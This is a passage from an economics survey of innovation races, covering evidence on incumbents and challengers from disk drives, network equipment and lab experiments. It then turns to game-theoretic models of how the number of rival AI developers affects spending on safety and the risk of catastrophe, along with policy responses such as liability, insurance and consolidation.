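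The threat of entry lowered the average firm's R&D intensity, which usually means research spending as a share of sales. But market leaders facing a strong threat invested more than other firms. Etro's theory predicts this for an incumbent that commits its budget first and faces free entry.

Letting firms describe their own markets avoids relying on official industry codes, which may group together companies that never compete. But it also makes the key variables managers' opinions, and a manager whose company spends heavily on research may be more willing to call it the market leader. Czarnitzki and colleagues tested in several ways whether R&D spending influenced the answers about entry, and concluded that it didn't. In the theory, leaders spend more because they commit their budgets before their challengers do, and the survey doesn't show whether that happened.

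### Measuring the incumbent's motives

The German studies show who invested more but can't separate the firms' motives. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) tried to separate them for the hard disk drive industry from 1981 to 1998. Desktop computers mostly used 5.25-inch drives in the 1980s and 3.5-inch drives in the 1990s. The incumbents, which already made the larger drives, were on average slower than new firms to start making the smaller ones. By the turn of the century, the firms that made only the larger drives had disappeared.

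Igami built a model of the industry and fitted it to annual trade reports. A 2011 draft of *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* explains that he first estimated how readily buyers would replace one kind of drive with the other, and what each kind cost to make. From those estimates he calculated the profit a firm could expect with any number of competitors. He then inferred the cost of adopting the new drive from the firms' actual decisions. This let him remove one motive at a time from the model and see how the timing of adoption changed.

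The draft measures the delay as the difference between the share of entrants and the share of incumbents that had adopted the new drive, averaged over the first half of the period.

| Simulation | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The industry as estimated | 10.3 |
| No replacement effect | 5.3 |
| No preemptive motive | 16.5 |
| Same adoption cost for incumbents and entrants | 51.7 |

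To remove the replacement effect, Igami split each incumbent into two firms, one making old drives and the other free to launch new ones without regard for the old business. This reduced the gap by about half. In the published version, the replacement effect explains at least 57 per cent of the gap.

To remove the preemptive motive, he had firms treat the number of competitors as something they couldn't influence. The incumbents' delay then grew by 59 per cent. In the draft, the preemptive motive narrows the gap by about six points, while the other motive widens it by about five.

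The preemptive motive was strong only for a short time. In the estimated model, an incumbent's chance of adopting the new drive in a given year rose to 37 per cent by 1988, just before demand took off, and then dropped to 1 per cent. By then about a dozen firms were making the new drives, and too little profit was left for another firm.

Any number of firms could make the smaller disk drive, and an incumbent that adopted it early could not keep the rest out, so the industry did not meet Gilbert's condition that a single patent must control entry to the market. Igami also simulated a rule under which only the first firms to adopt the new drive could ever make it. In that simulation, seven of the eleven incumbents adopted it immediately, and no entrant did. The result supports Gilbert and Newbery's reasoning about incumbents but suggests that the reasoning applied only weakly to the actual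 industry, which had no such rule.

The bottom row of the table needs more caution. Igami estimated that adopting the new drive cost an incumbent less than half as much as it cost an entrant. This is evidence against the popular view that large old firms are simply bad at innovation. But an entrant's cost included setting up in the industry, and it could recover most of that by selling the business later. Igami accepts that entrants may have been better at the innovation itself.

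All of these numbers depend on the model, which assumes that firms of the same type differ only randomly in cost and that they correctly foresee how the industry will develop. The model also deals with when a firm adopted a technology, not how much it spent on research, and a firm could spend heavily for years and still launch late.

Igami's draft also quotes the economist F. M. Scherer, who wrote in 1980 that case studies showed new entrants contributing a disproportionate share of revolutionary products. That fits Reinganum's result for drastic innovations. But case studies are weak evidence here, because people are more likely to write about a new firm that displaced an industry's leaders than about one that failed.

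### Do laggards fight or fade?

The best-known evidence that laggards try harder also comes from the disk drive industry. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, chose the industry because racing should be especially easy to see there. He found that firms trailing the leader innovated more than the leader did, even after he allowed for differences in technological opportunity, shortages of finance, and firms joining or leaving the industry.

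Lerner's result was weaker among firms that made drives for their own computers, and at times when many new firms were entering. Lerner thought rivalry might matter less in those cases. A company that builds drives for its own machines is partly protected from other drive makers, and a firm with dozens of competitors has little reason to watch any particular one. The result is less likely to be an accident of the data because it faded where racing should be weakest.

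Lerner saw his findings as consistent with Reinganum's work. But the challenger in her model is behind only in sales, so Doraszelski's model better fits a firm that is behind in technology and innovates more.

Product cycles are also a possible explanation, and a simpler one that doesn't involve strategy. A firm that has just launched the best drive on the market may be at the start of its cycle, while the firm behind it is about to replace its older drive. The laggard would then be more likely to innovate the next year even if both firms spent the same amount on research every year.

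The results differ for network equipment. *An empirical study of technological leadership and persistence in product innovation* (Fontana, Moriniello and Vezzulli, 2013), a conference draft, examined 1,818 hubs, routers and switches that 265 firms launched between 1990 and 1999. These devices connect computers within an office or a campus.

To decide who was leading, the study estimated how much each technical feature added to a product's price. It used these estimates to place every product on a single scale, then measured how far each firm was from the best technology available. Firms closer to the best technology were more likely to launch another new product in the next period. Leaders in one kind of equipment were also more likely to keep innovating in a related kind.

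Both results can be true, because a new product meant something different in each industry. Customers for network equipment benefited from buying compatible products from a single manufacturer, so a leader had good reason to fill out its range with products that weren't technical advances. Fontana and colleagues expected laggards to launch mostly imitations or low-end products. Their measure shows who kept launching products, which is not quite the same as who was advancing the technology.

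The strength of the effect also varied between the three markets. A few firms dominated the market for routers, the most complex product, and newcomers found it almost impossible to enter the expensive end. Both young and established companies sold switches, which were new in the 1990s. A leader's record of repeated launches may therefore be partly due to barriers that kept others out.

*Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* tests a racing model on disk drives from 1977 to 1997 and suggests that the age of a technology affects who wins. When a generation of drives was new, small firms that made an advance brought it to market themselves. As the generation matured, small firms licensed their advances to others instead, and the leading firms kept their position.

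This pattern resembles the theoretical difference between a challenger that can enter a market and one that can only sell its invention to the incumbent. It also means that a researcher can find laggards overtaking or leaders holding on in the same industry, depending on which years they study.

High-end mainframe computers are a third case. According to Fontana and colleagues, Khanna (1995) found that their designers behaved as though they were racing when they competed at the technological frontier. This suggests that firms respond to their rivals, as all the racing models assume, but it doesn't by itself show whether the leader or the laggard responds more strongly.

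Studies that count patents tend to find that firms that are already successful are more likely to keep innovating. Geroski and co-authors (1997), as described by Fontana and colleagues, found that a firm with at least five patents was about twice as likely as one with four to keep patenting every year for more than three years. Cefis and Orsenigo (2001) found that firms at the two extremes were the most likely to stay as they were. Those with no patents usually continued to have none, and those with six or more in a year usually continued to innovate.

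Cefis (2003) later found that innovation was more persistent in industries where each advance builds on earlier ones. This supports the idea that a lead lasts longer when past research makes current research more productive. But a persistent innovator isn't necessarily outspending its rivals. It may be better at research, or have more money every year for reasons unrelated to the race.

### Does having a rival raise investment?

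Since the 1960s, economists have asked whether firms do more research in competitive industries or in concentrated ones, where a few firms have most of the sales. They usually compared many industries at a single point in time. Igami's 2011 draft sorts the results into three groups. Some early studies found more research in concentrated industries. Others found less, including one by Blundell and colleagues (1999) on British firms. A third group found an inverted U, with the most research at intermediate levels of concentration.

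The third group is best known for a 2005 article by Aghion and co-authors, but Scherer had already reported an inverted U in 1967, and other economists found one in the 1980s. The shape therefore doesn't depend on a single set of data.

It is much less certain that competition causes this pattern. Suppose one firm invents a far better product and takes 90 per cent of the sales. A researcher who later studies the industry will find it concentrated, with a strong record of innovation, and may conclude that concentration encourages research, when the research produced the concentration. Cohen (2010), in a survey that Igami cites, made this a central criticism of the approach. He argued that demand and technological opportunity determine both how many firms an industry has and how much research they do.

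Some researchers, including Blundell and Aghion and their co-authors, use instrumental variables to try to avoid the problem. They look for something, such as a change in trade rules, that affects research only by changing the amount of competition. Cohen still thought that comparisons between industries had taught economists little about the role of these underlying factors. Gilbert blamed the mixed results on poor data, deep differences between industries, and a failure to allow for the conditions that theorists had shown to be important. For example, a study that combines industries with strong patents and industries with weak ones may be averaging two opposite effects.

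Following a single industry over time avoids some of these difficulties. Igami and Uetake (2016), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, returned to disk drives for the years from 1996 to 2015, when mergers and closures reduced the number of manufacturers worldwide from about a dozen to three. They estimated that innovation rises as the number of firms increases from a very low level, and then levels off instead of falling.

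Their simulations suggest that the authorities should stop mergers once an industry like this has five firms or fewer. On these estimates, the first few rivals matter much more than later ones, so going from ten firms to nine makes little difference. The relationship also varied over time and between more and less productive firms, so the threshold of five is not fixed, even for disk drives.

The German survey on entry instead measured the threat of new competitors. It found that the average firm invested less under that threat, but market leaders did not follow this pattern. Spending per firm can fall while the industry's total rises, as in Loury's model.

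Four of the studies described so far are about disk drives, because the industry's records are unusually complete and it went through several generations of technology in twenty years. Much of what economists know about leaders and laggards therefore comes from one industry, in which progress was rapid, many firms competed and no single patent kept rivals out.

### Races in the laboratory

An experiment can put the same person ahead in one race and behind in the next, which an industry study can't do. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 people play ten races each, with a new opponent every time. The first player to collect 16 points of knowledge won the race and a prize of 20 units of experimental money, worth five Canadian dollars.

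In each round, both players chose at the same time whether to spend nothing and gain no points, spend 0.2 units and gain one point, or spend 0.8 units and gain two. If both invested, each received an extra point, which represents a spillover that only a firm doing its own research can absorb. Progress itself did not depend on luck, and each player could see everything the other had done.

In this game, the theory predicts that players who are level will both work at full effort. A player two or more points behind should quit, and the leader should then coast to the finish at one point a round. When the gap is a single point, both players should choose their effort unpredictably.

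If two players start with nothing and play as the theory predicts, the race ends in a tie after six rounds. Each pays 4.8 and receives half the prize, for a profit of 5.2. Together they earn 10.4, but they could have earned 16.8 by working slowly. A player who starts two points ahead of a rival who quits needs 14 slow rounds, pays 2.8 and keeps 17.2. If the rival stayed in and matched a leader working at full effort, it would lose the race after five rounds and be 4 units poorer.

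The table gives the average effort people chose, on a scale from 0 to 2. Players began the long races with 0 to 4 points and the short races with 8 to 12.

| Position at the start of the round | Long races | Short races |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Leader | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Follower | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Players who were level put in the most effort, leaders put in less, and followers put in the least. Effort follows the same order in Grossman and Shapiro's two-stage race when both firms are near the finish. Players who started with a small lead won about 95 per cent of the time.

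However, many followers kept investing when, according to the theory, they should have quit, and leaders often worked harder than they needed to. The averages include rounds in which the gap was only one point and some effort made sense, but those rounds probably don't explain all of the extra effort. The theory predicts no wasted spending in races with an unequal start. Kassab and Xie found some, though less than in races with an equal start.

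Followers seem to have learned to give up. In the sessions that began with long races, their average effort fell from 1.10 to 0.95 in the short races that followed. In the sessions that began with short races, it fell from 0.97 to 0.59. Since effort fell whichever kind of race came first, experience is a more likely cause than race length.

Kassab and Xie also report that players invested more in a round if they had received the spillover bonus in the round before, and interpret this as an incentive effect. But players received the bonus only if they had invested in that earlier round, so part of the relationship may be that people who invest once tend to invest again.

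Not all earlier experiments found that leaders try harder. Kassab and Xie describe one in which Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 model of a race with uncertain progress. Zizzo found only limited support for the model. Leaders did not invest more than followers, and investment did not change with the size of the gap as the model predicts.

The difference between the two experiments may come from luck. In Kassab and Xie's game, a follower can calculate that a determined leader will win. When progress is uncertain, a follower can still hope to get lucky, so it has more reason to stay in the race. That would fit the theoretical finding that a laggard keeps competing when it has a real chance of taking the lead. The experiments also differ in other ways, so a proper test would have to vary only the amount of luck.

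Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) studied races with several prizes and no final finish line, based partly on Hörner's model. According to Kassab and Xie, players responded less to changes in the rules than the standard theory predicts, and a quantal response equilibrium described their choices much better. In such an equilibrium, people usually pick the best option but sometimes pick a worse one, and they make a mistake less often when they would lose more by it. They also know that others make mistakes.

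The most extreme predictions weaken if players can make mistakes. A laggard that expects a perfect opponent should quit as soon as it falls behind, but one that expects the leader to err occasionally has some reason to continue. The near-instant pre-emption in the models of Fudenberg and colleagues therefore seems the least likely of the theoretical results to appear in its pure form, at least among people like those who take part in experiments.

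In another experiment, Kassab and Xie report, Aghion and co-authors (2018) had players make step-by-step innovations under weaker or stronger product-market competition. Stronger competition raised investment by players who were level and lowered it among laggards, which fits the theory behind the inverted U. Because the researchers set the strength of competition themselves, Cohen's objection that innovation may have caused the market structure doesn't apply. The experiment supports these two effects more than the inverted U itself, which also depends on how much of the time firms are level.

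In an experiment by Silipo (2005), which Kassab and Xie summarize, players in a race could do their research together or separately. Players who started level would have raced hardest against each other, but they were more likely to cooperate than players who started with one ahead. The cooperation broke down as the players approached the finish.

### Why field and laboratory results can disagree

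Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers count. Experiments record every player's spending, while most industry studies record patents or products, and a firm can produce more of these while spending less. In Doraszelski's race, the laggard can spend more and still be less likely to win, so someone who counted only discoveries would conclude that the leader was trying harder.

Patent counts that include sleeping patents also overstate an incumbent's contribution to progress. Even research budgets can mislead when they are expressed as a share of sales. A start-up that spends $1 million on research out of sales of $2 million has an R&D intensity of 50 per cent, while an incumbent that spends $100 million out of sales of $2 billion has an intensity of 5 per cent. The start-up's intensity is ten times as high, although the incumbent spends a hundred times as much.

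Industry records also tend to contain too many survivors. Suppose ten laggards each spend $10 million a year. After falling further behind, six close and the other four raise their budgets to $15 million. A researcher with data only on the survivors will find that laggards respond to a setback by spending 50 per cent more, but the total for all ten has fallen from $100 million to $60 million. Lerner allowed for firms leaving the industry, and the first German survey included firms that had not yet entered a market, but neither study could include projects that a company dropped before anyone outside knew about them.

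In an experiment nobody drops out of the data, but the rules are much simpler than a real industry's. Kassab and Xie's players knew the size of the prize, the distance to the finish and their rival's exact position. A drug company may know none of these. The players also could not buy their rival, license its results, hire its staff or switch to a different line of research, which are some of the main ways a real laggard might catch up.

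The players in that race also had no existing business, so the experiment can show how people behave when they are ahead or behind in research, but it doesn't test the replacement effect. The German surveys distinguish firms by their position in the market but provide little information about who was closer to a discovery. A finding that challengers outspend incumbents in Germany therefore doesn't contradict a finding that leaders outspend followers in a Canadian laboratory.

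The setting may also have kept some followers in the race for reasons that would not affect a company. The prize was only five dollars, so losing it did little harm. A round took about a minute, so a follower who quit at the start of a long race might have to watch a cautious leader for another 14 minutes. Spending 0.2 units, or five cents, to stay involved could easily have seemed worth it.

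## How the number of rivals changes spending on safety

In the models so far, a firm decides only how much to spend on research. A firm whose product could cause a disaster must also decide how much of its money, staff and computing power to use to prevent one. Most models of this choice assume a speed-safety trade-off, meaning that a firm cannot use the same resources both to go faster and to make the product safe.

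For AI the assumption is at least partly right. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at the AI company OpenAI, write in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that a careful developer pays for better data, more testing and research into a system's effects on society. It may also delay a release, and so could lose the advantage of being first. But some safety work also improves the product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper on insuring AI developers, points out that safety work is hard to separate from product improvement. A medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, for example, is both safer and easier to sell. The trade-off is therefore greatest for precautions that customers wouldn't notice.

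### A small model of the trade-off

A simple illustration shows why rivals matter. Suppose n equal firms race for a prize worth 1. Each puts a share x of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning is proportional to x, and a winner avoids disaster with probability 1 − x. A disaster destroys the prize, and the losers get nothing in any case. If every other firm chooses y, a firm that chooses x can expect

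x(1 − x) / (x + (n − 1)y).

A higher x makes the firm more likely to win but makes the prize less likely to survive. The best choice satisfies

(1 − 2x)(x + (n − 1)y) = x(1 − x).

The firms are identical, so in equilibrium y = x. The condition then becomes n(1 − 2x) = 1 − x, which gives

x = (n − 1) / (2n − 1).

A firm with no rival wins however slowly it goes, so it puts almost none of its resources into speed. With two firms, each puts in 1/3; with three, 2/5; and with five, 4/9. This share, x, is also the probability of disaster, so adding a second firm raises that probability from near zero to 33 per cent, while adding a fifth raises it only from 43 to 44 per cent.

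The firms would all prefer a slower race. With two firms, each can expect a payoff of 1/3. If both put only 1 per cent into speed, each could expect almost 1/2. But either firm could then put 9 per cent into speed while the other stayed at 1 per cent, and expect 0.82, so an agreement to go slower would not last unless something enforced it.

### The first formal model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gave the first formal model of this problem for AI. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that no disaster follows.

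The teams also differ from ordinary firms in how they feel about losing. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as there is no disaster. If e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In equilibrium, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), up to the maximum of 1. If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose 1/2 and five teams each choose 1/5. With five teams, halving the enmity e would double each team's safety level to 2/5. Doubling μ would have the same effect, because skill would then decide more of the races and a small cut in safety would change the winner less often. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same model, explains that when capabilities vary widely, a given level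 of safety reduces a firm's score by a smaller proportion.

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Suppose e is 1 and every team knows that one team is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.3, the second team could drop its precautions and overtake it, so the leader's safety level can't exceed its lead. When μ is 1, the average gap between two teams is 1/3, so the winner's average safety level is 1/3, compared with 1/2 when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With five teams, this information lowers the winner's average safety level from 1/5 to 1/6.

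*Racing to the precipice* concludes that danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. A team that knows the race is close can be sure that cutting safety would affect the result, while a team that doesn't know how close it is has to allow for the chance that it wouldn't. That conclusion is an argument against publishing capabilities, but not against letting rivals inspect each other's precautions, which could make a promise to be careful more believable.

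### Racing towards an expected loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) ask whether firms would race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even if they expected the outcome to be bad for them. AGI means AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a disaster when it arrives.

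They also find that firms can expect to gain from AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level, but above that level firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

The small model produces the same pattern if every firm also loses 1 when a disaster happens, whichever firm causes it. Each firm then puts a share x = (n − 1)/(3n − 1) into speed, and its expected payoff is (1 − x)/n − x.

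| Number of firms | Share put into speed | Expected payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |

All the firms in a race of four would be better off if nobody built AGI. But each stays in, because quitting alone would lower its expected payoff from −0.09 to −0.25. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a firm would suffer from a disaster caused by a rival even if it quit, so it may as well try to win. Her co-author Bueno de Mesquita adds that such firms may want regulation, because rules that bind everyone would relieve the pressure to cut corners.

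Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but reduces the risk of disaster when there are fewer firms than the critical number and increases it when there are more.

Adding time to the small model shows one way this can happen. Suppose firms discount at 5 per cent a year, and the risk of disaster still depends on the share of its resources a firm puts into speed. A firm with few resources that put them all into speed would have a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, and a firm with ten times the resources would have a hazard rate of 1 a year if it did the same.

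| Number of firms | Share put into speed, few resources | Share put into speed, ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.2% | 20.8% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 27.3% | 28.4% |

As in Lee and Wilde's race, a firm's reason to hurry is the difference in value between winning now and still being in the race. Extra resources bring the end of the race closer, so firms discount it less. With two firms, each expects to gain from the race, so a closer end makes staying in it more valuable. Each then has less reason to hurry and can spend more on safety. With five firms, each expects a loss, so a closer end makes staying in the race worse and gives each more reason to try to win at once. With three firms, each expects neither a gain nor a loss, so extra resources don't change how they divide their spending.

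Limiting access to computing power could therefore make a race between two firms slower but less safe. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda favours combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. But the changes in risk in this example are small, and the policy would require knowing which side of the critical number an industry is on.

A firm can sometimes gain by committing to caution. In the original two-firm model, suppose one firm commits to putting 25 per cent into speed instead of 33 per cent. The other's best response is to cut its own share to 31 per cent. The cautious firm's expected payoff rises slightly, from 0.333 to 0.335, but its rival gets most of the benefit, with a payoff that rises to 0.38. The rival also has to believe the commitment. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that commitments can sometimes improve welfare.

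### Why two rivals might be the worst number

Polborn, one of the three economists who built the AGI model, reached a different conclusion a year earlier about how the number of rivals affects safety. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), he finds that a single developer is safest, two rivals are the most dangerous, and further rivals make each firm more careful.

In this model, each firm decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser limits make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. Every firm deploys its technology, so the risk depends on the firm with the loosest limits. A firm with tighter limits than its rivals could loosen them to match without adding to the risk, so in equilibrium all the firms choose the same limits.

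Suppose the gain from winning is half the loss from a catastrophe. If each firm's chance of winning is proportional to the strength of its technology, and the risk rises in proportion to that strength, the probability of catastrophe falls from 9.1 per cent with two firms to 8.7 per cent with three and 6.8 per cent with five.

The two models differ in whether a losing firm's carelessness matters. In the small model, a firm's precautions matter only if it wins. With five firms, each wins a fifth of the time, so its carelessness endangers the prize only that often. In Polborn's model, a firm that loosens its limits beyond everyone else's raises the risk whether it wins or loses. As rivals join, the firm becomes less likely to gain from a slightly stronger product, but the added danger to it doesn't shrink much.

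The small model fits a race that ends when the first firm succeeds, while Polborn's model better fits an industry in which several companies release similar systems at about the same time. But Polborn assumes that five systems with the same limits are no more dangerous than one, because they share the same unknown threshold. If each system could fail in its own way, extra firms would add to the total risk even if each firm were more careful.

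His result also requires that firms value winning no more than they fear a catastrophe, and that they settle on the safest equilibrium available. There is always another equilibrium in which no firm imposes any limits, because one firm's caution achieves nothing if the others aren't cautious.

How much a small advantage improves a firm's odds of winning can affect the probability of catastrophe more than the number of firms does. Suppose two firms are racing, and the gain from winning is only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is about 7 per cent if a 10 per cent advantage in strength raises a firm's odds of winning by a third, and about 42 per cent if the same advantage multiplies those odds by 17.

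### How much faster three companies might race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much competition speeds up AI development. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies chooses what share of its computing power to use to make AI more capable. Safety research always gets 5 per cent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

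Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower company knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at one company destroys the future profits of all three companies. If there is no catastrophe, they compete for a commercial prize, and a company that finishes earlier is more likely to win it.

Gan compares this race with a rule that sets the same research share for every company, at the level that maximizes their combined payoff.

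| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for finishing early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A company slows down by another month only if the extra safety is worth the delay. Gan measures the extra safety by the reduction in cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over the whole takeoff period. Under the common rule, a month's delay has to reduce cumulative hazard by only 0.25 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is the cost of waiting a month for the profits, at the assumed interest rate. In a race between N companies, the reduction has to be at least

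Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly interest rate, κ measures how strongly an earlier finish improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

The first term reflects the shared hazard. Each company's system creates a third of the danger, and a company deciding whether to speed up ignores the harm to its rivals' profits. This triples the reduction in cumulative hazard needed to justify a month of delay, to 0.75 points. The second term reflects the contest for the prize and adds 7.5 points. A racing company therefore refuses to delay by a month if doing so would reduce the hazard by less than about 8.3 points.

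The contest and the shared hazard reinforce each other, so how much each contributes depends on the order in which Gan removes them. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between the race and the common rule. Removing it second, after making each company count the full hazard, closes only 39 per cent. The average of the two is 65 per cent, but it falls to 44 per cent in a version where racing carries a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 75 per cent. Gan's results therefore don't settle whether the contest or the shared hazard matters more.

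Adding companies makes the race faster in the main version of the model. Two companies would put 11 per cent of their computing power into capability research and face a 53 per cent risk of catastrophe. Four or five would put in 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and face an 81 per cent risk.

For these figures, Gan assumes that the number of companies doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given research share. Gan also tries a version in which every company adds a fixed amount of danger. Each company may then do less research as rivals join, much as Polborn's firms become more careful. Total risk still rises with each added company across the range Gan tests, from one to five, because more systems could fail.

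### How far to trust the 18 and 69 months

Gan's model assumes both the 18 months and the 75 per cent risk at full speed, which come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies would put half their computing power into capability research, and adjusted the strength of the contest until the model produced that share. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it depends on these inputs and on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger.

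The fit fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, because no strength of contest then makes companies choose a 50 per cent research share. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, though the survey questions did not cover a takeoff at full speed.

The common rule also nearly stops capability research. In the model, the only cost of waiting is interest at 3 per cent a year on the companies' future profits. The model leaves out what the public would lose by getting better medicines or cheaper services later. It also leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe, and including those would favour an even slower pace. The model explains why racing companies go faster than they would if they chose their pace together, but its figures depend too much on assumptions to serve as a forecast.

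### Sharing discoveries or slowing down alone

Gan finds that if all companies published their capability discoveries immediately, they would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule, even without one. They would advance together, so none could gain a lead. Each company's research would also bring every company, including itself, closer to danger, so it would take the full hazard into account.

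Near-instant copying also slows progress in Aghion and colleagues' model, but there the slowdown is a loss, while in Gan's it gives safety researchers more time. Real companies, however, publish late and keep some results secret, so they still have a reason to race. Publication would also help foreign competitors. Gan is concerned with losing control of an AI system, so the model doesn't consider people who might deliberately misuse what the companies publish.

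If only one company adopts the common rule's research share, the risk of catastrophe falls by about a quarter as much as it would if all three followed the rule. The other two cut their shares only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. The companies in Gan's model choose their research shares once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms adjust their speed throughout the race.

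### The White House Accord

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to set up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator reviews them, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development.

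In Gan's model, such an agreement doesn't slow the race, because each company gains as much from going faster as it did before. It could still reduce risk if the audits led companies to do more safety work. Suppose every company raised safety's share of its computing power from 5 to 25 per cent. The racing companies would also increase capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving nothing for customers, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. Under a common rule, the same share for safety would bring the risk to about 4 per cent.

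The model does not test whether the audits would work. An auditor who found a serious fault might persuade a company to postpone a release, so the accord could affect speed without mentioning it. Gan's conclusion is strongest for a company that satisfies its auditors without changing its timetable. Turning the accord into law would make the checks compulsory, but companies would still be rewarded for finishing first.

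### What can make rivals compete on safety

The models of Armstrong, Bueno de Mesquita and Gan all reward speed but give no extra sales for a safer product. In many industries, however, customers pay for safety. Askell and colleagues explain that buyers who know how safe products are will avoid dangerous ones or pay less for them. A company that sells an unsafe product may also lose its reputation and face lawsuits. A company whose rival has a safer product then has a reason to spend more on precautions.

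The risk of losing buyers deters a firm from cutting corners on safety only if the firm is likely enough to be found out. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which a firm that cuts corners may lose its buyers if they find out. Suppose the market is worth 100 in each round, careful development costs a firm 5, and cutting corners doubles a firm's speed and therefore its sales relative to each careful rival. If there are two firms and both are careful, each earns 45 a round. If only one cuts corners, it earns about 67 if nobody finds out, so it gains nothing from cutting corners if the chance of discovery is at least 33 per cent. With five firms, each earns 15 if all are careful, and a firm that alone cuts corners earns about 33 if nobody finds out, so the chance of discovery has to be at least 55 per cent to remove the gain.

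More rivals therefore make it harder for buyers to keep firms careful in this example, because each careful firm has a smaller market share to protect. The calculation covers only one round's earnings. If a firm lost its customers for years after a scandal, a lower chance of discovery would be enough to deter it from being careless.

Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers can judge the safety of advanced AI, just as airline passengers can't evaluate the software that flies the plane. Some of the people at risk may not be customers. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars because a brake fault could increase their stopping distance, which endangered pedestrians as well as buyers.

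The effect of competition on safety spending also depends on the kind of accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, but that they neglect research into rare catastrophes. Everyday failures annoy customers and give a company quick feedback, but it could ignore a rare catastrophic risk for years without losing a sale.

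Legal liability can protect people who are not customers by making the company pay for the harm it causes. In the original small model, if a winner that causes a disaster must also pay damages equal to the prize, every firm halves the share it puts into speed. With five firms, each puts 22 per cent into speed, less than each of two firms would without liability. *The Suicide Region* (2025) similarly calculates how much liability AI developers would need to face before waiting became worthwhile.

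Liability is limited because a company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody could collect damages after a large enough catastrophe. It should work best for accidents that are serious but leave the company solvent and the courts functioning. Compulsory insurance could extend it to somewhat larger accidents, since an insurer may be able to pay when the developer can't.

The reward for being first may also be smaller than the models assume. Askell and colleagues note that later entrants can learn from a pioneer's research and its customers' reactions, which may outweigh the advantages of an early start. If so, a company loses less by taking its time. They also regard a company that cares only about profit as something of a worst case, because many people who run or work at AI companies care about the effects of their products.

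### The case for and against consolidation

If additional rivals make a race more dangerous, a government might allow AI companies to merge or limit how many can take part. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation improves welfare in some circumstances. In a dangerous race, part of the benefit may be slower innovation, which competition authorities usually worry a merger will cause.

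In the original small model, a merger improves safety most when it creates a monopoly. Going from five firms to four reduces the risk of disaster by less than 2 percentage points, while going from two to one eliminates almost all of the risk.

But a monopolist is safe in that model only because it is in no hurry and would bear the loss from a disaster itself. Suppose instead that it discounts at 5 per cent a year, and that putting all its resources into speed would give it a hazard rate of 1 a year. It then puts 18 per cent of its resources into speed if a disaster would destroy the whole prize, but 66 per cent if it would lose only a tenth of the prize and most of the harm would fall on other people. Two competing firms that stood to lose the whole prize would each put in 35 per cent. A monopolist that can ignore harm to others may therefore be more dangerous than two rivals that can't.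 It also has less reason to worry about its reputation, because its customers have no other supplier.

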